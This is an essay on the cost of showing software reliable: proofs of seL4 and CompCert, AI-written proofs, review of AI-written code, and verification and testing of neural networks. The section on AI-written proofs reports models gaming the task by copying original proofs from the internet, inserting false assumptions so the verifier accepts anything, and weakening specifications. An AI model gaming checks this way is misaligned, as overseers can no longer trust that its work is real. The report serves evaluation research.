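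Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, puts the cost of seL4 at less than $400 per line in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). He also says that Pistachio, an earlier microkernel that a similar team built without a proof, was only two to three times cheaper. For comparison, Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb that certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria costs $1,000 per line, which would be $8.7 million for seL4.

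All these comparisons come from seL4's own developers, and Heiser's figure leaves out one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. If a person-year costs $200,000, the full 25 person-years cost $5 million, or about $575 per line. That is still well below the $1,000 rule of thumb, though that figure is only a rough guide.

### Larger specifications

The cost of a proof rises steeply with the size of what engineers try to prove. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues found in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015) that the length of a proof grows roughly as the square of the size of the formal statement, so a statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long. Their study covered 15,018 lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total.

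Heiser therefore warns in *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) against comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code. A larger project can have a higher ratio even if its engineers are just as productive. Lines of proof are also an imperfect measure of effort, as Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) discuss.

If engineers could split a specification into ten independent parts of equal size, each part's proof would be a hundredth as long as the proof of the whole, and the ten proofs together would be a tenth as long. Such a split is difficult for a microkernel because its parts depend heavily on one another.

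The exponent is zero only while the specification stays the same, because the cost of a proof then doesn't depend on p. If the remaining failures come from timing, the compiler or a broken altimeter, engineers can only rule them out by proof if they specify more, and by the square law each addition makes the proof longer. Nobody has measured how many nines of reliability such additions provide.

### What testers found in proved software

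Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

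One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and after about six years of processor time Csmith had found no mistranslations in the new version. It never found any in CompCert's optimising stages, where it found many in the other compilers.

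Testing also greatly improved LLVM, a compiler without a proof. In an experiment with a million random programs generated by Csmith, version 2.6 of LLVM mistranslated 0.25% of them and version 2.8 only 0.0002%. That is a gain of about three nines in two releases, during which LLVM's developers fixed bugs that Yang and colleagues had reported. However, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result is weak evidence about programs that use them. CompCert's proof isn't limited to the kinds of program that Csmith can generate.

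*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three proved systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved program to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

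Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a single read from a network connection returned only part of a request, because its code treated each read as a whole request. Two of the tool bugs were worse, because they could make IronFleet's verifier accept incorrect programs.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study and looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols themselves, but found none. Mature systems without proofs had many. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2017) objected that proof should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. LLVM's improvement suggests he has a point, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

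Testers found no faults in the proved core of CompCert or the three distributed systems, but they found faults outside the core in all four. Four successes out of four are weak evidence by themselves, because they show only, at 95% confidence, that at least 47% of such proved cores would pass similar testing. A much better reason for confidence in the core is that a proof assistant checked every step of the proof. An assessor's prior confidence θ in the whole system should stay low until somebody has tested the parts outside the core.

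The edges are small, typically a few hundred lines, and Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But if the edges must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, showing this by testing still takes 3/p hours. So even when the cost of a proof doesn't rise with the required reliability (an exponent of zero), the proof doesn't remove the cost of testing the rest of the system.

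If the proof also covers the system's edges, it can support a claim of any failure rate, however low, but an assessor can be no more confident in that claim than in the specification and assumptions. An assessor who thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious mistake in them can be at most about 98% confident that the system will never fail, unless other evidence reduces that doubt.

### Proofs written by AI

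AI models can now write many of these proofs, and the proof assistant rejects any wrong steps. The table shows results on proofs about programs.

| Proof tasks | Model | Success rate | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Rust systems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.9% | $13.65 |
| SeVerus, with no supporting lemmas | GPT-6 Sol | 87% | up to $5 per attempt |
| NTP4VC-Pearl, small hard programs | GPT-5.5 | 89.2% | $3.90 |
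| 50 of the NTP4VC-Pearl tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | $10.60 |
| seL4 theorems | AutoReal-Prover | 51.7% | not given |

The first two rows come from *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026). VeruSAGE-Bench supplies the lemmas that each proof needs, which makes the work easier than in a new project. Silva and colleagues took six finished projects and removed supporting lemmas in stages, creating a series of levels for each target. At the first level, the model had to prove one missing lemma. At the last, it had to prove the target with none of the original supporting lemmas.

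GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, completed the last level for 52 of 60 targets. The other eight were among the largest and accounted for most of the levels, so Sol succeeded more than half the time on only 35% of levels. On one property of Anvil, a system for managing clusters of computers, the original proof used 655 lemmas, and Sol succeeded only when it had almost all of them.

Sol took only 39% more steps each time the number of missing lemmas doubled, far less than the square law might suggest. But 88 of its 107 failed attempts ran out of their $5 budget, so this figure understates the work that the hardest proofs need.

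The NTP4VC-Pearl results come from *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used an agent for Isabelle and counted only the cost of successful proofs. The paper also estimates what it might cost to prove seL4 with AI. The seL4 proof involves about 70,000 separate goals. At $12.60 per goal, the cost for another agent tested mainly on mathematics, the total would be about $0.9 million. At $3.90 per goal, it would be $273,000, or about $31 per line of C, compared with Heiser's figure of nearly $400 per line for the whole project.

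That figure is optimistic, because people would still have to state the goals and prove the ones the agent couldn't, which are probably the hardest. The evidence from seL4 itself is also less encouraging. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), AutoReal-Prover, a small model that can run on an organisation's own computers, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (52%). An earlier study had reached only 27% on a different sample of seL4 theorems.

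Prices also depend heavily on the model. In Silva and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna did almost as well as Sol at about a fifth of the cost. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which concerns mathematical proofs, reports that the cost per solved lemma differed more than tenfold between models of similar accuracy.

Cheap proofs may help most when a program changes. Xu and colleagues count about 140,000 distinct goals over seL4's history, twice the number in the current proof. After a patch, operational testing might have to start over, but a proof assistant can recheck all the old proofs automatically, and an AI could attempt to repair any that fail.

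The AI still needs some supervision. In a preliminary run, Sol downloaded the original proofs and copied them in 11 attempts, so Silva and colleagues cut off its internet access. Sol also took shortcuts in 13% of attempts and Luna in 24%. The most common shortcut was inserting a statement that makes the verifier assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. Luna sometimes weakened the specification. A separate checker caught these changes, and the models usually then produced a real proof.

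### Will specifications become the main cost?

In all these tests, people had already written the specification, and the original proofs showed that the targets were provable. An engineer on a new project wouldn't know whether a proof had failed because the AI wasn't good enough or because the program was wrong. Luna stopped 17 times because it judged a task impossible, but in six of those cases another Luna attempt solved the same level.

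If proofs make up 80% of a project's cost (an invented figure, because the studies don't give a breakdown) and AI makes them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 28% of what it was, and the other work's share rises from 20% to 71%. Much of that other work would be writing the specification and checking the assumptions. An AI can draft a specification, but someone who knows what the system is for has to judge whether it is right. Leveson's chemical reactor would have overheated even if the software had been proved correct under the programmers' reading of "controlled variables".

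Writing specifications will probably become the limiting cost for ordinary code, although this is an inference from tests that leave out the writing of specifications. Nobody knows how to write a full specification for a network that finds runways in photographs, and proofs about these networks cover narrower properties.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, so people still have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

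The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. The main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold rise, but two other methods put the average effect at only 14–18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. These percentages imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but that about nine times as many were not reviewed by any person.

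The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That is weak evidence about rare faults like those in Adams's IBM data, since developers don't reverse a change because of a fault that hasn't appeared. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

A study by He and colleagues found that when people did review AI-written changes, the reviews drew about 9% more comments and took 20% more time from the first human review to acceptance, but didn't go through more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds. The added work per review looks modest, and nothing in these figures suggests a higher cost exponent.

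Many projects avoid even that surcharge by skipping the review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers of level A software can't skip it, because DO-178C requires an independent check of the code. If verification makes up 60–70% of the cost at that level, as DDC-I estimates, an AI that did all the other work for free would cut the total cost by only 30–40%.

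## Which evidence is lost when a component is learned

Reviewers can read code that an AI has written, but reading the parameters of a trained network tells them almost nothing about what it will do. Some safety engineers conclude that learning makes high reliability much more expensive to demonstrate. Their argument has four steps:

1. Testing can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates, so confidence in them has to come from reviewing requirements, design and code.
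2. A trained network has no chain linking each requirement to particular lines of code.
3. Nothing that developers offer in place of that chain earns as much confidence yet.
4. Claims about a trained network therefore depend on testing, which has a cost exponent a of 1.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough, and that machine learning lacks the chain from requirements to implementation that conventional assurance depends on.

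If the argument is right, learning replaces the shallow cost curve of certification with the much steeper one of testing.

### How much review is worth

One objection is that code review has never produced a measured failure rate, and German and Mooney found no clear benefit from the extra checks at level A. If review contributed nothing, confidence in written code would depend on testing, as it does for a network, and being unable to read the network would not weaken the evidence for its reliability.

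In an afternoon, a reviewer can find code that mishandles an airspeed sensor, while testers might wait years for the conditions that trigger the fault. In the conservative Bayesian method, review only has to justify some prior confidence θ that the software meets its engineering goal; it doesn't have to produce a failure rate by itself. But nobody knows how much confidence review justifies, so the amount a neural network loses without it is also unknown.

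At moderate failure rates, a network may have better quantitative evidence of reliability than written code. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) note that existing standards set failure-rate targets for a whole safety function but not for its software, because software faults are systematic. They want a target for learned components, which probably still contain faults after development, and they think engineers have good methods for estimating how often those faults will cause failures.

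### Why training differs from compiling

Developers can reply that a learned component still offers plenty to review, including its data, training procedure and network architecture. A requirement that the runway-finding network work in fog might lead them to collect 20,000 photographs of runways in fog and record where each came from. Reviewers of ordinary software read the source code and rely on a compiler to translate it into the machine code that runs on the aircraft, which they rarely read. Perhaps the data plays the role of source code in a learned component, and training plays the role of the compiler.

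Training a network differs from compiling a program because a programming language has rules about what a valid program must do. Csmith could expose compilers' mistakes by comparing their results, since correct compilers have to agree. No rule determines what a network trained on 20,000 photographs must do with a new one. Two training runs that start from different random parameters will usually produce networks that disagree about some photographs, even if neither run has gone wrong. Engineers can trace the requirement for fog as far as the data, but they have to measure whether the network has learned it.

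### What "correct for every pedestrian" means

The requirement may be incomplete. Suppose a driverless car's camera network must detect every pedestrian. It isn't obvious whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child whose head shows above a parked car, or a person on a poster counts as a pedestrian. Someone also has to decide how far away the network must detect people, and how many pixels a person must fill before a miss counts as a failure.

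Even what counts as one failure is unclear. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second and a pedestrian is in view for three seconds, the network has 90 chances to detect them. One miss hardly matters, but 90 in a row could be fatal. A network that misses pedestrians in 1% of pictures might miss almost nobody completely if the misses are scattered, or one person in 100 if it misses the same people in every picture.

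Programmers get vague requirements too, as in Leveson's chemical reactor case. But they have to settle a question before they can write the code that deals with it, and a reviewer can then dispute their decision. With a trained network, the answer may depend on how people happened to label the training pictures, and the labellers may have disagreed.

Some learned components have much clearer requirements. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* describes a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an unmanned aircraft's nose wheel is from the centreline of a taxiway. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and is as hard to trace as any other network. But its output is a distance, so engineers can compare it with the measured distance and count any error beyond a stated limit as a failure.

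### Who labels the truth

The test oracle for a pedestrian-detection network is usually a person who labels pictures, and people make mistakes. Kläs and colleagues give an example in which developers want 99.99% confidence that their network meets a requirement to miss fewer than 0.2% of stop signs. If they test it on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, they can accept up to 148 misses when every label is correct, but only 63 when 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

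The limit falls this far because Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a failure. This assumption is pessimistic, but they point out that the pictures people find hard to label are often the ones the network gets wrong.

They make a similar deduction for use outside the conditions the test represents, such as driving into France in a car tested in Germany. Nobody can test all such conditions representatively, so they count every case as a failure. If these cases make up 0.05% of use, the miss rate the test has to demonstrate falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. Wrong labels bring it down to 0.05%.

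These deductions don't shrink as the target failure rate falls. With 0.1% of labels wrong, this method can't support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000, however long the test runs. Beyond that point, each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as many labels, with a tenth of the error rate. If more accurate labels cost more, the cost exponent of testing rises above 1.

How far the exponent rises depends on the kind of mistakes labellers make. If each labeller is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two labellers will both be wrong on only one picture in 10,000. Each further labeller makes it 100 times rarer for all of them to be wrong, so the exponent barely changes. But if a picture shows only a dark shape at the roadside, every labeller may make the same wrong guess, and hiring more won't help.

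### Data audits, coverage and explanations

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging evidence by comparing how likely it would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Suppose engineers validated a test oracle on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. The oracle's good record would be just as likely whether or not it handles the new requirements correctly, so the record is no evidence that it does.

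By the same comparison, a substitute for code review can raise θ from 50% to 90% only if its evidence is nine times as likely for a network that meets its engineering goal as for one that doesn't.

A data audit is the most developed substitute. Kläs and colleagues cite 2021 guidance in which Hawkins and others ask developers to show that their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to justify any gaps. But Kläs and colleagues found no proposal for estimating how such gaps affect the failure rate.

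Failing an audit is stronger evidence about a network than passing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of networks that meet their goal would pass the audit, and so would 70% of those that don't. Passing raises θ, the probability that the network meets its goal, from 50% to only 58%, while failing lowers it to 14%. For example, a lack of snow photographs in the training data is a serious warning, but a network trained on thousands of snow photographs can still fail in snow.

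Coverage measures for written code don't transfer easily to neural networks. DO-178C requires tests of level C software to execute every statement, but running a network on a single photograph may execute nearly every statement in its code. One alternative is to count how many of the network's units, the small calculations it consists of, the tests have switched on and off. A network with 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ on-off combinations, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Switching each unit on and off at least once is much easier, but it is less informative than the equivalent check on written code. A programmer can usually work out from an unexecuted line what situation the tests missed, but nobody may know what an unactivated unit is for.

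Testers can also try to cover the conditions of use, such as weather, lighting and camera angle. Ten conditions with four settings each have about a million combinations but only 720 pairs of settings, which is few enough to test. Testing every pair is a good way to find faults in known conditions, but it can't cover a condition that nobody listed. Passing every test also doesn't provide a failure rate unless testers know how often each pair occurs in service.

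Interpretability methods try to explain how a network reaches its answers. If engineers find that the runway network relies on the colour of the grass, they have a strong reason to distrust it. Finding that it relies on the runway's edges in 1,000 photographs is encouraging, but the network may rely on something else in the next photograph.

A complete explanation could restore the missing chain, because reviewers could compare the explained rules with the requirements, but they would first need to know that the explanation was accurate. If it matched the network's behaviour on 99.9% of photographs, the remaining 0.1% could contain all the failures. Showing by random testing that the mismatch rate is below p would take about 3/p photographs, which is the amount of testing the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

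### Estimating a network's failure probability

Dong, Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about making quantified claims for learned components in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Their method is partly meant to supply evidence for the prior confidence that Xingyu Zhao, a member of the group, took as given in the driverless-car calculation.

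They divide the possible inputs into small regions within which the right answer shouldn't change. For each region i, they use operational data to estimate Opᵢ, the chance that the next input will fall there. They then sample inputs within the region to estimate λᵢ, the chance that the network gets one wrong. The overall chance of failure is the sum over all regions:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Their main example is a network that sorts points on a square into classes. They divide the square into 250 × 250 regions. Checking each region takes 0.04 seconds, so checking all 62,500 takes about 42 minutes. The table compares the network's error rate on ordinary test data with the method's estimate, for this data set and two others.

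| Data set | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

Dong and colleagues take the lower estimates as a sign that these networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the estimates could also be low because the method misses some errors. Many regions contain no labelled point, and for those the method treats the network's most common answer as correct, so a region that the network always gets wrong would count as a success. That would make the gap widest where data is sparse, as it is in the table.

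Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong if a network fails consistently in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label more of those regions. But the method's 97.5% upper bound for the main example, also about 0.49%, doesn't account for this problem. If the test points represent real use, the ordinary error rate is probably a better guide.

The space of possible photographs has too many regions to check them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise pipes, barrels and other objects, Dong and colleagues compressed each picture from 196,608 values to eight, used the compressed pictures to estimate how common each kind of picture was, and checked a random sample of regions. They also tested a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. In both cases, the estimates stabilised as they sampled more regions.

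Dong and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of training. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to mislead the network, lowered the underwater network's estimated failure probability. For the robot, it reduced average precision, a measure of how well the network detects signs, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability if it lowers accuracy too much.

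The results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, are harder to interpret. Adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the method's estimate of the failure probability, so a developer's choice between the two networks would depend on which measure they used. The method treats all small alterations within a region as equally likely, so it gives a lot of weight to speckled pictures that a camera might never take.

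The testing law also applies to sampling regions. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of the regions that together make up a share p of use, engineers must sample about 3/p regions. At 6.7 seconds per region, the time taken for CIFAR-10, this would take about 230 days on one computer for p = 10⁻⁶. Proof and rare-event search can reduce the work within each region, but engineers still have to find the regions where the network fails.

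### What a lower prior confidence costs

If developers can't review the runway network as they would review code, their prior confidence θ might fall from 90% to 50%. With an engineering goal ε a hundred times stricter than the claim, the conservative Bayesian formula then requires about four times as much failure-free testing, which is roughly what the classical test requires. An assessor with even less confidence could use the classical test instead, so the amount of testing needed would rise no further than that.

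A network's developers may also have to settle for a weaker engineering goal. If they are 90% confident only that the failure rate is below half of p, the required testing doubles. If the best goal they can defend is p itself, the formula can't support the claim, and they again have to use the classical test.

For failure rates that testing can demonstrate, losing this evidence adds to the cost of assurance but doesn't by itself change the exponent relating cost to reliability. The difference between learned and written software is much greater at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, where regulators accept development assurance for written software. If they don't accept similar evidence for a network, its developers need three billion hours of failure-free running.

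How much learning worsens the cost curve depends on how much one trusts the certification of written code. An assessor who trusts DO-178C to deliver the failure rates that the FAA wants will conclude that learning raises the exponent from about 0.14 to 1, while one who gives the standard no credit will conclude that the exponent for showing reliability was already 1 for written code. The evidence that certification works is too thin to show which assessor is right, although few people would fly in an aircraft whose software nobody had reviewed.

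### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby think developers should avoid relying on such claims about the network. Every system that interacts with the world needs a model of its surroundings, and in a driverless car a learned perception system builds that model. According to the dependability view described in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), nobody can assure the model's accuracy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They want engineers to design and assure the whole system, which may include simpler components that limit what the network can do.

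Dong and colleagues also start from the whole system. They list its hazards, trace how a wrong answer from the network could lead to each one, and work back to the failure probability that the network can be allowed. In the underwater case, misidentifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline. The two approaches differ mainly over how far to trust the final number. Ordinary testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000, so the dispute is largely irrelevant to a system that needs no more than that from its network.

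Kläs and colleagues separate the two kinds of evidence by having developers make one argument that they have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable and another that the failure probability is below a target. Good design and analysis help the network meet the target, but developers have to estimate the failure probability from evidence about the network's specified conditions of use, its test results and its operation. This agrees with the last step of the argument against learned components, although Kläs and colleagues present their approach as a way to get such components approved.

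When Dong and colleagues wrote in 2022, standards for AI-enabled systems were missing, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still a proposal. They looked instead to principles that regulators already used for other technology. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators require a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They suggested judging learned systems against human performance in the same way.

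Setting a target based on human performance requires a record of how often people fail at the job. Crash statistics provide that record for drivers, but Dong and colleagues warned that there might be too little data on human divers and remote operators to set a target for their underwater vehicle. They urged manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

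## Checking trained networks: proof, sampling and rare-event search

Random testing needs about 3/p trials to demonstrate a failure rate of p, whether people wrote the software or trained it. Engineers can sometimes avoid running that many trials by proving that a network's answer is the same throughout a region of inputs, by adding noise to an input and measuring how stable the answer is, or by directing their tests towards rare failures.

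### Proving that an answer can't change

Most of the networks that engineers try to verify contain ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose a tiny network has two such units and has to recognise a runway as the brightness changes by an amount x, between −1 and 1. The lead of the right answer over the wrong one is:

y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

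The answer changes only if y falls below zero. Bound propagation computes the range of each unit in turn. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out a change. But the two units can't both be 1, because one requires x to be positive and the other requires it to be negative. If the verifier treats positive and negative x as separate cases, one unit is zero in each case, so y is at least 0.5 and the answer never changes.

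Modern verifiers combine the two steps by computing bounds, splitting a unit into its "on" and "off" cases if the bounds are too loose, and computing the bounds again. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that delays these splits until it needs them and can handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The prototype's 45 networks have 300 units each, so splitting every unit in one network would produce about 10⁹⁰ cases.

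No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample checks it quickly, but finding one can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations. Solving it means deciding whether any assignment of values to the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true.

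*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how to turn such a puzzle into a network. Each input represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One output reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied, and the other becomes positive if any input lies between 0 and 1. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 hidden units. A method that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is this hard even for networks with one layer.

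### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Trained networks are usually much easier to verify than the worst case. In a small region of inputs, bounds often show that most units are always on or always off, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. A case counts as decided if the verifier proved the property or found a counterexample.

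| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the advice over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions in every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
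| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |

Early attempts to verify some of the ACAS Xu cases took days, and some never finished. Three tools have now decided all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They found violations of the property in 47 cases and proved it in the rest.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but their calculations are harder to bound. Difficulty also depends on the cases chosen. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only a single pixel, and the transformers' developers removed the cases that a simple method could prove.

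Training also affects how long verification takes. One set of tests in the competition report used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Making one of these networks wider raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. Across six networks and 60,000 images, 2,994 attempts timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

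Some of the verifiers made mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark that its developers had proposed and that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but that benchmark contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere.

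A proof assistant checks each step of a proof about ordinary code, but the competition doesn't yet require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this requirement a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, the second-place verifier, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck received no penalties on the main benchmarks, but passing those tests doesn't prove that it is correct on other problems.

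Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round the result of each calculation. If two answers have almost equal scores, the network may give different answers on different hardware.

### Why robustness is not a failure rate

The failure rate p doesn't appear in any of these proofs, so their cost exponent a is zero, as it is for proofs about ordinary code. But most of the image proofs are about local robustness, which means the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of one particular picture.

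One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier also proved that changing every colour value by up to 2/255 of the full range can't make the answer wrong. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classifies only 57.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier proved that the answer withstands those larger changes for 35.5%.

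A robustness certificate shows that a network gives the same answer for every input in a region, but someone still has to know whether that answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) constructs misleading pictures and then certifies that every picture within some distance of each one gets the same wrong answer.

The proved regions also cover almost none of the pictures a camera will take. Each photograph in this data set has 3,072 colour values. A region that allows each value to move by 2/255 in either direction spans about 1/64 of that value's range, so covering every possible picture would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ regions. Most possible pictures are meaningless speckle, but nobody knows how many regions would cover the realistic ones. Estimating the share of future photographs outside the proved regions requires random sampling, and showing that this share is below p again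 takes about 3/p photographs.

Proof is much more useful for networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, including the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, so engineers can state a requirement for a whole range of encounters and prove it. The safety certificates in the table cover every state of a simple controlled system within set bounds. If the requirement and the model of the surroundings are right, a proof for such a network supports an arbitrarily low failure rate as well as a proof for written code does. A learned component with five inputs may therefore be cheaper to assure than a large written program.

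### Certifying an answer by adding noise

Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee without looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture with random noise added to each, runs the existing classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture hardly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer has a large enough majority.

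The noise on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least q, with q above one half, it stays the most common answer for every picture within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(q). A share q of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations above its mean. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values.

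Nobody knows q exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, and the true probability of that answer is q, the chance of this happening is qⁿ. Setting that chance to α, the accepted risk of a false certificate, gives q = α^(1/n), and the certified radius is:

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

| Noisy copies n | Radius when α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
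| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Taking a hundred times as many samples raises the radius by only about half, from 2.5σ to 3.8σ. Doubling the original radius would take about 17 million samples. The testing law applies here too, because n agreeing samples can only show that the chance of a different answer is below about 6.9/n. The radius depends on how far out in the tail of the bell curve that chance lies.

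Extra confidence reduces the certified radius only slightly, though. With 100,000 samples, cutting the risk of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion shrinks the radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

Engineers could increase σ instead of taking more samples, but the network then has to recognise noisier pictures and makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues reported that their classifier was correct, with a certified radius of 0.5, on 49% of pictures from ImageNet, a large set of photographs. A change of that size could alter one colour value by half its range. Spread evenly over a typical picture of about 150,000 values, it would alter each by a third of one brightness step, which is too little to see.

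Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since certifying 30 pictures a second with 100,000 noisy copies of each would mean running the network three million times a second. The certified region is a ball of small changes around one picture, so it doesn't cover fog or a different camera angle. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes, but those regions would still have to contain the changes that occur in service, and the limits on turning robustness into a failure rate would still apply.

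### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate directly. Engineers run tests under conditions that make failures more likely, then weight the results to correct for the change. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, where p(x) is the natural probability of the input x and q(x) is its probability in the test. The average over all test runs is an unbiased estimate of the natural failure probability, provided every input that could cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

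Suppose the runway network fails when thick fog, a low sun and a dirty lens coincide. If these conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in 1,000, the failure probability is 10⁻⁹. Engineers can use a simulator to make each condition occur in half the test runs, so that all three coincide in one run in eight. To correct for this, they give each failure a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. A test of 1,000 runs would produce about 125 failures and an estimate of about 10⁻⁹, with a typical error of about 8%.

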